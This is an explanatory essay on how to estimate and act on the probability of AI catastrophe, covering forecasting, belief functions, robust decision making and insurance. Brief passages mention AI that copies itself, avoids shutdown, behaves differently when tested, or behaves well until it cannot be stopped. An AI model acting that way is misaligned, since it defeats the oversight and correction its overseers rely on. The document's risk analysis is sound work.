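The argument from Knight's urn, that people act on some odds whether or not they state them, also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor. They say Khan's 15% is about a thousand times what they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist, so their limit for that label is about 0.015%. They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That judgment compares two probabilities, and it has no better reference class than the estimates they reject.

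Their partial answer is that governments should choose policies that make sense over a range of possible risks and are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. Governments then don't need a single number, but they still have to say where the range ends. Compulsory incident reporting might be sensible whether the risk is 0.01% or 20%. Leaving development unrestricted could look fine at 0.01% but reckless at 20%, so anyone who recommends it needs a reason to exclude the higher figure. A range is easier to defend than a single estimate, and Dempster-Shafer theory can work with ranges.

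If the estimates are unreliable, the true risk could be higher or lower than estimated. Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why forecasters might exaggerate it. For example, people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and a high p(doom) can signal membership among safety researchers. In a footnote, they set aside the opposite biases because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. A reader commented under the essay that a policy should also do more good than harm if the risk is high.

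The evidence favours the reader's side of this exchange. A burden of proof determines who must justify a policy, and it doesn't make an overestimate more likely than an underestimate. The forecasters underestimated AI progress, which is the kind of error Narayanan and Kapoor left out. That doesn't show that the superforecasters' 0.38% was too low, because the sceptics in the 2023 study already expected very capable AI by 2100 and still thought extinction unlikely. But it is a reason to worry about underestimates as well as exaggeration.

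The last reply is that forecasts make people accountable. Someone who says only that AI is "probably fine" never has to change their mind, but a forecaster can say in advance what evidence would change theirs. The 2023 study looked for such tests. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would take a demonstration seriously, and the concerned group would worry somewhat less if years of progress produced none. Forecasts do make people accountable in this way, but slowly, and most of the disagreement would remain. The institute expected the answer to one of its top questions to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

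Narayanan and Kapoor have consistently accepted forecasts of measurable milestones. Narayanan co-wrote Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the founding paper of the panel that gave the 2026 figures. The paper surveyed 339 experts on questions such as what share of American working hours AI will assist in 2030, for which the median answer was 18%. The panel later asked about catastrophes too, but Narayanan's part in founding it doesn't commit him to endorsing those questions.

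Their position on policy has changed more. In 2024 the two wrote that governments should reject restrictions on AI development. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, a joint piece with people who expect much faster progress, Kapoor (2025) supported independent audits, keeping AI from running critical systems on its own, and preventing AI from improving itself without monitoring. The last of these would restrict at least one kind of development. As of November 2026, the two don't seem to have withdrawn their objection to extinction probabilities.

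### Multiplying the steps

Many people estimate p(doom) by multiplying the chances of successive steps, such as somebody building extremely powerful AI, the AI having harmful goals, and nobody stopping it. An analyst does the same along one path of an event tree.

To warn about this method, titotal cites Nate Silver's 2015 forecast for Donald Trump. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying these gives 1.6%, which Silver reported as 2%, but Trump won the nomination. Silver had probably ignored the correlation between the stages, and most AI risk models also ignore the correlation between their steps.

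Uncertainty about the steps can also mean that the risk is probably well below its average, as Bates emphasizes in *Dissolving AI Risk*. Suppose there are four steps, and we think the true probability of each is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, independently of the others. Each step averages 50%, so the overall risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. But of the 16 equally likely combinations, 11 give a risk below 3%, and one gives 41%. Bates takes the optimistic view that we probably live in a low-risk world, though he admits that a pessimist could point to the chance that the danger is much greater than the average suggests. For somebody who must decide now, the average is still 6.25%. The spread matters if research could reveal which world we are in before the decision.

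The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne turned the method round by listing ways to survive. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, sets out their four "survival stories". Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Humanity bans the research. Powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us. Or people can reliably detect and disable systems that do have such goals. Doom requires every story to fail:

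P(doom) = P(no barrier) × P(no ban, given no barrier) × P(bad goals, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three).

Estimating the risk from four survival stories is logically the same calculation as estimating it from a four-step path to doom, and somebody who gives every event 50% will get 6.25% either way. The difference is psychological. Suppose a cautious person thinks that any specific prediction about the future deserves only 20%. Asked about the four steps to doom, this person calculates 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Asked about the four survival stories, the same person gives each story 20%, so each has an 80% chance of failing, and the risk is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The second answer is 256 times the first, about the same as the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group in 2023. It is worth doing the exercise in both directions because people can then notice that their two sets of answers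 can't both be right.

In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) suggests using the two methods together for a related reason. Paths to doom, like the scenarios in a risk model, give only a lower bound on the risk. A list of survival stories leaves out other ways to survive, so it gives an upper bound. Dung thinks Cappelen and his co-authors neglected "multipolar" stories, in which there are many superhuman AI systems instead of one. Such systems might restrain each other, for instance. The bounds are only as good as the probabilities used to calculate them, and if they came out at 0.16% and 41%, they would still leave a wide range.

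Grossi argues that even within the four stories, assigning 50% to each is the wrong way to express ignorance. The best tools for overseeing powerful AI may themselves be AI, and they work only if developers can give AI safe goals. If developers have already failed to do that, half the possible methods of oversight won't work. The chance that oversight succeeds then drops from 50% to 25%, and the risk rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%. Another refinement of the same kind raises it to 10.4%. The formula already allows for this, since it uses the chance that oversight fails after everything else has failed. But people who enter 50% for every term have not really considered that condition.

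Grossi also shows that a small change can lower the estimate. Adding a fifth layer for survival stories that nobody has thought of, with a 50% chance, halves the risk to 3.1%. If there are four such stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%. Nobody can say how many unknown stories there are, so he doubts that the method can justify any number or range. Another problem is that one safeguard can weaken another. If governments tried and failed to ban powerful AI, safety research might stall in the meantime, leaving people less able to control the AI that eventually appeared.

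Writing the steps down still has some value. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a long dispute in California among oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and government agencies. An explicit model focused the discussion on particular assumptions, and 20 of the 22 organisations ended up supporting the same plan. They had the advantage that engineers and biologists could investigate the matters in dispute. If two people put the probability of AI catastrophe at 1% and 30%, a model would at least show whether they disagree about the technology, its goals or the competence of governments, which the numbers alone don't show.

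### An outsider looks into it

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers tried to work out what he thought by going through the arguments. He writes that he had worried more about climate change and knew he had given AI much less thought. He had even avoided the subject, because he was afraid of what he would have to do if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years.

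Gowers describes the debate as a series of layers. The bottom layer contains the objections that occur to people immediately, the next contains the standard replies, and so on. His main objection in early 2025 was that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He now places most of his earlier arguments in the bottom layer, and says he is "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position. Asking which layer someone has reached is a good test to apply to their p(doom), because two people can both say 1% when one has worked through the replies and the other has never heard them.

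Gowers does calculate that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of the total risk, but it does require an estimate of how much the work would change that risk, which is no easier to measure. Gowers nevertheless agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. His stated reason is that he doesn't know how worried he ought to be and the stakes are too high to leave that question unresolved.

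## Can deep uncertainty be expressed without a single probability?

A single percentage would hide the kind of doubt that Gowers describes. Somebody who says 10% may have a lot of evidence for that figure or hardly any. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests that officials keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks ordinary probability works reasonably well for computer intrusions, which are common enough to count. For existential risk from AI, where ignorance matters more than chance, he uses Dempster-Shafer theory.

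### Belief and plausibility

Suppose you have seen three faces of a die. One has a star and two are blank. At least one of the six faces has a star and at most four do, so your belief in rolling a star is 1/6 and its plausibility is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the faces you have seen have stars, or 5/12, if you treat each hidden face as equally likely to have a star or be blank. The gap between belief and plausibility comes from the three hidden faces, and it would disappear if you turned the die over and saw them.

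In ordinary probability theory, an analyst divides a total of 1 among the possible outcomes. Dempster-Shafer theory also lets the analyst assign part of the total to a group of outcomes without dividing it further. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) gives the example of a system failure that any of three components could have caused. An expert puts 30% on component A and knows nothing about B and C. The usual approach would give B and C 35% each, although the expert has no basis for an even split. In Dempster-Shafer theory, the 70% can go to "B or C". Belief that B was the cause is then zero, because no evidence points to B in particular, and its plausibility is 70%.

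For AI, Lohn uses three numbers that add up to 1: how certain an expert is of catastrophe, how certain the expert is of no catastrophe, and how ignorant the expert is. For the die, they would be 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief in catastrophe is the first number, and the plausibility of catastrophe is the first plus the third.

Lohn applies this to the 250-fold gap between the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 study. These invented triplets would produce it:

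| | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of none | Ignorant | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

Both groups have the same belief in catastrophe. They disagree about how good the case for safety is and how much they don't know.

This is possible, but it depends heavily on how Lohn converts a triplet to a probability. He divides the first number by the sum of the first two and leaves out the ignorance, so the concerned group's 25% comes entirely from the 0.2% they think they know. If both groups split their ignorance evenly between catastrophe and safety, the concerned group's probability would be about 50% and the other group's about 25%, so the gap would shrink from 250-fold to twofold. Lohn also doubts that the real groups had the same belief, because they relied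 on different arguments. Nobody asked them the extra questions, so we don't know what their triplets were.

### Two experts, several answers

Lohn next imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. To combine their views, an analyst has to decide what the other 85% and 80% mean.

The remaining 85% and 80% could represent ignorance. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses somebody, you have 80% belief in that person's guilt, but the other 20% is not evidence of innocence. If the experts' estimates work the same way, the evidence for catastrophe fails only if both experts are unreliable. The chance of that is 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%, so belief in catastrophe is 32%. Its plausibility is 100% because neither expert has given any evidence against it.

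The remainder could instead represent confidence in safety, in which case the experts partly contradict each other. Multiplying their numbers gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement on safety, which leaves 0.29 for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which leaves belief at 3% but raises plausibility to 32%.

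Lohn also tries a compromise in which the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and counts the other 70% as ignorance.

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Confidence in safety | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Confidence in safety | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Confidence in safety, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
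| Confidence in safety, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

Belief depends far more on what the remainder means than on which rule is chosen. An official who hears only "15%" and "20%" can't tell which row applies, and this is the best argument for Lohn's extra questions.

The 4.2% is odd because it is lower than either expert's figure. When neither expert assigns any weight to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem for two people who started at 50% and each found independent evidence against catastrophe. If both had instead started at 1% and independent evidence had raised them to 15% and 20%, Bayes' theorem would put the combined probability at about 81%. Neither calculation is right for AI experts, who have mostly read the same papers. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, a kind of geometric averaging that would combine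 15% and 20% into about 17%.

### Paradoxes and proofs

Lohn concedes that no combination rule suits every case and that some results are paradoxical. Sentz and Ferson describe the best-known paradox, from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and assigns 1% to a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure that the patient has a concussion and also assigns 1% to a tumour. Dempster's rule makes a tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor has ruled out.

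Yager's rule would assign 99.99% to ignorance, which seems more sensible. But the problem may be the inputs more than Dempster's rule, since each doctor has completely ruled out the other's diagnosis. If the analyst allows a 1% chance that each doctor is unreliable, Dempster's rule puts belief in a tumour at about 1.5%, and in meningitis and concussion at 49% each. An analyst who combines AI experts with opposite views should be equally careful about letting any of them rule something out completely.

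The computer scientist Judea Pearl raises a more basic objection in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990). He argues that belief measures the chance that the evidence proves a claim, not the chance that the claim is true. In his example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter will guess which by tossing a coin. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is 50%, but his belief in winning is zero, because neither result of the toss guarantees a win while the filling is unknown. If Mary tells him the filling, his belief rises to 50%, whichever filling it is. Somebody who acted on belief would therefore pay for information that couldn't affect the odds.

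Sometimes people want to know whether something can be proved. Pearl (1999), in *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions*, describes a teacher who hates working on Tuesdays and will do so only if no other timetable is possible. This teacher needs the probability that Tuesday will be unavoidable. A regulator who requires a company to demonstrate that its AI system is safe is asking a similar question. A low belief in safety would be a reasonable ground for saying that the company hasn't done so, but it would not mean that the system is probably dangerous.

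Pearl also denies that the gap between belief and plausibility reliably measures ignorance, which is how Lohn wants to use it. Suppose one of three prisoners is guilty, each equally likely, and a jailer truthfully names the second as innocent. If the first prisoner is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and we don't know how he would choose. The first prisoner's probability of guilt could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 50%. Dempster's rule gives a belief and a plausibility of 50% each, so there is no gap, even though we still don't know how the jailer would choose. Pearl does praise the theory as a rich language for describing evidence, and Lohn quotes this in its defence. That praise supports using triplets to find out what an expert thinks, but not basing a decision directly on the combined result.

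The inputs are still guesses, as Lohn admits. They could even be worse than guesses at probabilities, because forecasters have had more practice with those. He mainly hopes the new terms will make discussion clearer, and he thinks high plausibility figures may push governments to act. But ignorance alone can make plausibility high. Someone who knows nothing about AI has to assign 100% plausibility both to AI causing a catastrophe and to AI preventing one.

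### Ranges of probabilities

Another approach keeps ordinary probabilities but uses many of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this to a committee whose members each have an exact opinion that fits the evidence. Every member gives a coin known to be fair a 50% chance of landing heads, but their answers for a coin of unknown bias range from 0 to 100%.

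A range of probabilities can explain choices that no single probability can. Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. Yet they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely. They seem to prefer known odds. The chance of red is exactly 1/3, while the chance of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

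Ranges are also useful when nobody knows how two failures are related. Two independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time. Without assuming independence, the chance that both fail could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. An analyst who reports the whole range avoids the assumption of independence that made two reactor pumps look a hundred times safer than they were.

When new evidence arrives, each committee member updates by Bayes' theorem. Suppose the members put the chance that an AI system is dangerous between 1% and 50%, and the system then produces a test result that is ten times as likely from a safe system as from a dangerous one. The range falls to between 0.1% and about 9%. But a range of 0 to 100% would stay the same after any number of such results, because it always includes members who are certain, or so close to certain that the results barely move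 them. To learn anything, an analyst has to exclude the extremes, and that takes judgment. Evidence can even widen a range. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and you learn that it landed heads if and only if some claim you know nothing about is true. Your probability of heads then goes from 50% to a range of 0 to 100%.

In practice, a wide range of probabilities may not rank the options. Suppose halting a project costs 1 unit and would prevent a catastrophe that costs 100. Halting is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. If the committee's range is 2% to 20%, every member favours the halt, and their disagreement about the probability doesn't affect the decision. If the range is 0.12% to 20%, the members disagree about whether to halt. Had the committee reported only an average of 10%, halting would have seemed worthwhile and the disagreement would have been hidden. Making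 the halt a tenth cheaper wouldn't resolve this, because the threshold would only fall to 0.9%, which is still inside the range.

Defenders of ranges reply that if the evidence doesn't favour either option, a good theory should reflect that. This is a fair account of what people know, but an official still has to choose. The philosopher Adam Elga raised a similar problem with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit, but someone whose range for heads is 0 to 100% could refuse each in turn. Some decision rules forbid refusing both, though the best-known of them gives strange advice in other cases. The philosopher Seamus Bradley, who defends imprecise probabilities, applied them to climate decisions in his thesis and reached largely negative conclusions. A precautionary rule such as maximin,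 which picks the option with the best worst case, can settle the choice, but it needs a separate justification.

### Policies that survive many futures

Robust decision making starts from policies instead of probabilities. Lempert and Popper developed it at the RAND Corporation from the early 1990s, while working on climate change and the transition of eastern Europe's communist societies to market economies. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) explain that the analyst begins with a proposed policy rather than a best estimate of the future, and runs a computer model thousands or even millions of times with different assumptions each time. The analyst then searches the results for the conditions under which the policy fails, and looks for a change that would fix the weakness. Lempert gives the example of Sacramento's 2016 regional transport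 plan, which had to improve mobility and equity while meeting strict greenhouse-gas targets.

Here is a tiny version for AI, with invented scores out of 100:

| Policy | AI is safe | AI is dangerous and gives warning | AI is dangerous and gives no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted development | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitoring, with a halt after any warning | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| Ban | 40 | 40 | 40 |

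Monitoring does well in the first two futures and fails in the third. A planner who knows this can work on that failure, for example by developing ways to detect models that behave differently when tested, or by restricting models whose test results nobody can trust. A p(doom) of 10% would not show where monitoring fails.

The analysis can test a policy only against futures that someone has put into the model. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the central limitation of current risk analysis for frontier AI, because there are many possible catastrophes that analysts haven't thought of. It proposes generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically, which should lengthen the list of futures to test, though nobody could show that the list was complete. Sacramento's planners also understood traffic better than anyone understands how an AI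 system might escape control.

Robust decision making doesn't always avoid the question of probability either. If the first two futures in the table are equally likely, monitoring beats a ban unless the third has a probability above 50%. But monitoring's score of 0 in the third future may be far too high if that future ends in extinction. If the score is −4,000 instead, a ban becomes better once the probability passes about 1%. The sceptics of 2023 would probably put the probability below that threshold and the concerned group above it, so they would still choose different policies.

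## Can insurers price a catastrophe that has no precedent?

Some people hope that insurance premiums would give a more trustworthy estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe than surveys do, because an insurer who misjudges a risk loses money, while a forecaster loses some reputation. They also hope that AI companies would take more care in order to lower their premiums. Neither can happen unless insurers are willing to cover catastrophic AI risk.

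### Where cover stops

In 1982 Baruch Berliner listed eight criteria for an insurable risk. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, shorten the list to six. Four are familiar from motor insurance: losses must be random, independent, possible to estimate and not deliberate. The other two are that the largest possible loss has a limit and that the premium suits both sides. With ordinary risks we can also take it for granted that the insurer will have enough money to pay and that somebody will be alive to claim. Here is a rough check of four AI harms:

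| Harm | Many independent cases | Estimable frequency | Limited size | Solvent payer | Surviving claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a legal citation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model that thousands of companies use fails | No | Partly | No | Up to a point | Yes |
| An AI-assisted attack cuts off a country's power | No | Barely | No | Perhaps a government | Yes |
| Extinction | No | No | No | No | No |

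AI models' invented answers meet all six of Leung and colleagues' criteria. But thousands of companies that share a model could claim at once, like the owners of houses on the same flood plain. Leung and colleagues reviewed 26 insurance products and exclusions and found none that covered this accumulated loss.

A catastrophe may also be too large to insure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that one costing the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, and that larger ones are nearly uninsurable. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the most cover any company can assemble at $20 billion. He works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), so he has no obvious reason to understate the limit. But after talking to insurers, he thinks only a few would cover catastrophes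 caused by AI, selling a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. He expects almost none to sell cover much above $500 million.

Extinction is uninsurable for a different reason, which is that nobody would be left to file a claim. Even a perfectly competitive premium therefore contains no estimate of how likely extinction is. Suppose an insurer sells an AI developer $2 billion of cover and sees a 1% chance this year of an accident that uses all of it. Expected claims are $20 million. If the insurer also comes to believe that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, it has no reason to raise the price, because extinction would not add to the claims it has to pay.

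### Exclusions and new policies

Many older policies don't mention AI, so insurers may owe money for AI losses they never priced. In 2025 and 2026 they began to exclude these losses. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, produced exclusions for generative AI that American insurers could adopt from 1 January 2026. W. R. Berkley filed a broader "absolute" exclusion in late 2025, and AIG and Great American filed their own. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by August 2026 there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force and no state-licensed product to replace the lost cover. In October, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quoted the head of the broker Marsh warning of "real confusion and uncertainty".

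Other insurers saw a business opportunity. Armilla, which sells policies backed by the Lloyd's market in London, launched AI liability cover in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. AIUC offers up to $50 million to companies that go through its audit. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, mainly against a gradual loss of accuracy. Its subsidiary HSB began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026.

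Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products. Where insurers had taken a visible position, they claimed to cover the threat in 52.7% of cases, left coverage unclear in 27.5% and excluded it in 19.7%. These figures come largely from marketing material, so the share that insurers would pay for is probably lower.

None of this insurance is large enough to cover a catastrophe. The $50 million policy is 0.25% of Trout's $20 billion limit, and he thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure. According to EconoFact, the largest AI companies are already struggling to buy as much cover as they want.

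### Pricing without a record

When insurers have few past claims, they use catastrophe models, which simulate many possible years and calculate what a set of policies would pay in each. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) describes how officials simulated a ransomware attack through a large email provider 10,000 times, using policies modelled on those of 23 small insurers. The average loss was $20.5 million a year, about 6% of the $338 million that the insurers collected for cyber cover. But in the model, losses had a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding $1.7 billion in a year, five times those premiums. An insurer can cover the average loss from premiums, but it needs spare capital or reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, to cover such a bad year.

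Modellers have to supply the assumptions about how often attacks succeed, so running a model 10,000 times is not like having 10,000 years of records. Models also cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. Trout finds that insurers have done well with those dangers and badly with unforeseen ones. Life insurers, which model epidemics, came through COVID-19 fairly well. Business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily, partly because courts rejected exclusions they had relied on.

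Trout cites cyber insurance as a success. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers $3 billion, yet cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. But Trout acknowledges that cyber insurers limit or exclude many catastrophic losses. Their profits are good evidence that they can price the losses they cover, but weak evidence that they could price a catastrophe.

Trout's most interesting case is nuclear power. A 1981 study worked backward from premiums and concluded that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, whereas the Rasmussen report had estimated once in 20,000. Trout cites a 1992 analysis of actual accidents that found the insurers' figure more accurate. But the longer worldwide record shows about one large meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, which makes the insurers' figure ten times too high. Premiums also cover expenses, profit and the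 insurer's uncertainty, so a probability calculated from them will usually be too high.

The same caution applies to AI. Insurers typically aim to pay out 40% to 60% of premiums in claims. If they did so on Trout's quotes of 6% to 10%, they would expect a total loss once every 17 to 42 years. We can't tell from the price alone whether they believe that or are charging extra because they have no idea how likely a loss is.

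### Terrorism after 2001

Before the September 11 attacks, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they then excluded terrorism or raised prices sharply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 because it feared that construction and other business would stall.

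Under the current rules, insurers must offer terrorism cover to most commercial customers, who don't have to buy it. The government helps only if attacks cost insurers more than $200 million in a year. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its eligible premiums from the year before, and the government then pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in eligible premiums and $700 million in losses would pay the first $200 million and 20% of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government would pay the other $400 million. It recovers some or all of its spending through a levy on commercial policies, sometimes with a large extra charge. Once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes any more.

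The programme expires at the end of 2027, and bills in both houses of Congress would extend it to 2034. It has kept terrorism cover available and fairly cheap, but the Treasury Department concludes that private insurers are still "unable to absorb" the risk. An insurance trade association told the department that terrorism is fundamentally uninsurable because insurers can't predict when attacks will happen. The backstop has let insurers sell cover even though they still can't predict this.

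Few AI catastrophes would qualify for the US government's terrorism insurance programme. The Treasury Secretary must certify that people committed the act to coerce the public or influence the government, which rules out ordinary crime and loss of control over an AI system. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a think tank, argues that the programme doesn't suit cyber risk in general and wants a separate federal scheme for it.

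### Nuclear liability

Electricity companies largely refused to build reactors until they could get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability and required them to carry insurance. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site must now have $500 million of private insurance, which costs a site with one reactor about $1.1 million a year. If an accident costs more than that $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in all. With a surcharge of up to 5% and the site's private insurance, the total is a little over $16 billion.

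Beyond that, Congress decides what to do, and the act doesn't specify a source for the money (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The Service adds that reactor owners pay their contributions at no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. No accident since 1957 has used up the first layer, and Three Mile Island cost the scheme about $71 million.

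AI has too few developers to copy this directly. If six companies had to match the reactor owners' $15 billion, each would owe $2.5 billion after an accident at any one of them. Some could afford that, but the arrangement would still cover only about the first $16 billion of a loss, and the public would bear the rest.

### Making insurers cost AI disasters

Each year the terrorism programme also requires insurers to calculate what they would owe under their existing policies after a hypothetical attack, which the Treasury Department describes down to the map coordinates. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, while malware disables a large cloud provider. The insurers' estimates add up to $14.6 billion, including $12.9 billion for the cyberattack. The government would pay $4.8 billion of the total. *We Don't Need to Wait for an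 AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the government require similar estimates for severe AI scenarios.

Carpenter and colleagues think a regular exercise would build expertise before a disaster and suggest precautions companies could take now. They note that the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. They concede that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off other catastrophes. But they reply that insurers already know how to estimate much of the damage from a cyberattack or a biological weapon, whether or not AI was involved. In 2001, people also thought terrorism was uninsurable.

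This is a good proposal for estimating the size of a disaster, but it would not produce a probability, because the insurers assume the attack has happened. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the discipline of underwriting to reduce the weight given to implausible catastrophes, but in the existing exercise officials choose the scenario and nobody asks the insurers how likely it is.

The exercise would need two changes for AI. First, it would have to include liability policies, because lawsuits against developers could be a large part of the cost of an AI disaster. The Treasury Department usually leaves these policies out because insurers find the claims too hard to predict. Second, the government would have to ask about total damage, including uninsured damage. If it asked only about existing policies, every new AI exclusion would lower the estimated loss without reducing the harm.

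### Would premiums make developers careful?

Supporters of "regulation by insurance" often cite car insurance as an example. LawAI argues that insurers profit when their customers have fewer accidents, so they act as private regulators, for instance by offering safety training. American nuclear insurers inspect reactors and charge more to insure the ones they rate worse. Trout reports that these ratings agree fairly well with regulators' findings.

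The main objection is that a company can't lose more than it owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it is too poor to pay for the harm it causes. For example, a developer worth $100 billion might have a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $1 billion, which is 1% of its worth. Full insurance at a fair price would cost the developer its entire worth every year, so the developer has no reason to buy any.

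Trout replies that the biggest developers could pay for a $20 billion accident themselves, because firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft have net assets in the hundreds of billions. He is right about accidents of that size, but those are also the accidents these firms least need to insure against. He expects that, if left to choose, they would use captives, which are insurance companies they own. He would therefore require leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of catastrophe cover from an outside insurer, preferably a mutual the industry owns jointly.

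Such a rule would have a limited effect on the imaginary developer's premium. The expected claims on a $2 billion policy are $20 million a year. A safety measure that halved the risk would reduce the public's expected damage by $50 billion a year but lower those claims by only $10 million. If the developer's managers took the danger seriously, the prospect of losing everything would be a much stronger incentive, worth up to $500 million a year.

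Trout thinks that competition for market share and overconfident founders make AI companies neglect disasters that may never happen, and this is the best part of his case. Insurance can counter that neglect because a premium is due every year, and an insurer can refuse cover until a developer adopts a particular safeguard. Trout also expects measures against insurable catastrophes to reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two have the same causes. That seems plausible for security against theft of a model, but less plausible for measures against a system that behaves well until no one can stop it.

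An insurer must also be able to tell a careful developer from a careless one. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the verification methods insurers would need to reduce risk as well as price it. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors would lose money after an AI disaster. Developers that score badly on a safety index would pay higher interest. These bonds could bring in more capital than insurers have, but somebody would still have to calculate the index, and METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's own methods would detect a higher risk.

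For losses too large for any insurer, Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure developers itself and charge them according to their risk. He admits that a government couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either, so that part of the premium would be a tax on risk. The tax might still make developers more careful, but officials would have to choose the probability of catastrophe themselves, and they would have no money at stake if they set it too low.

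## Does cost-benefit analysis still work when extinction is a possible outcome?

Officials need to estimate both the probability of a catastrophe and its cost in money before they can tax AI developers according to the risk they create, or decide how much to spend on reducing it. Governments already put a price on deaths when they decide whether a safer road junction is worth building. It is unclear whether they can use the same method when a catastrophe could kill everyone.

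### The value of a statistical life

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. To include deaths in this sum, economists look at what people pay for small reductions in their own risk. Suppose a new road junction would remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for each of 10,000 people. On average it would save one life, though nobody knows whose. If each person would pay $1,000 for it, the total is $10 million, which economists call the value of a statistical life.

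Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or look at what people spend on bike helmets and airbags and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The U.S. Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

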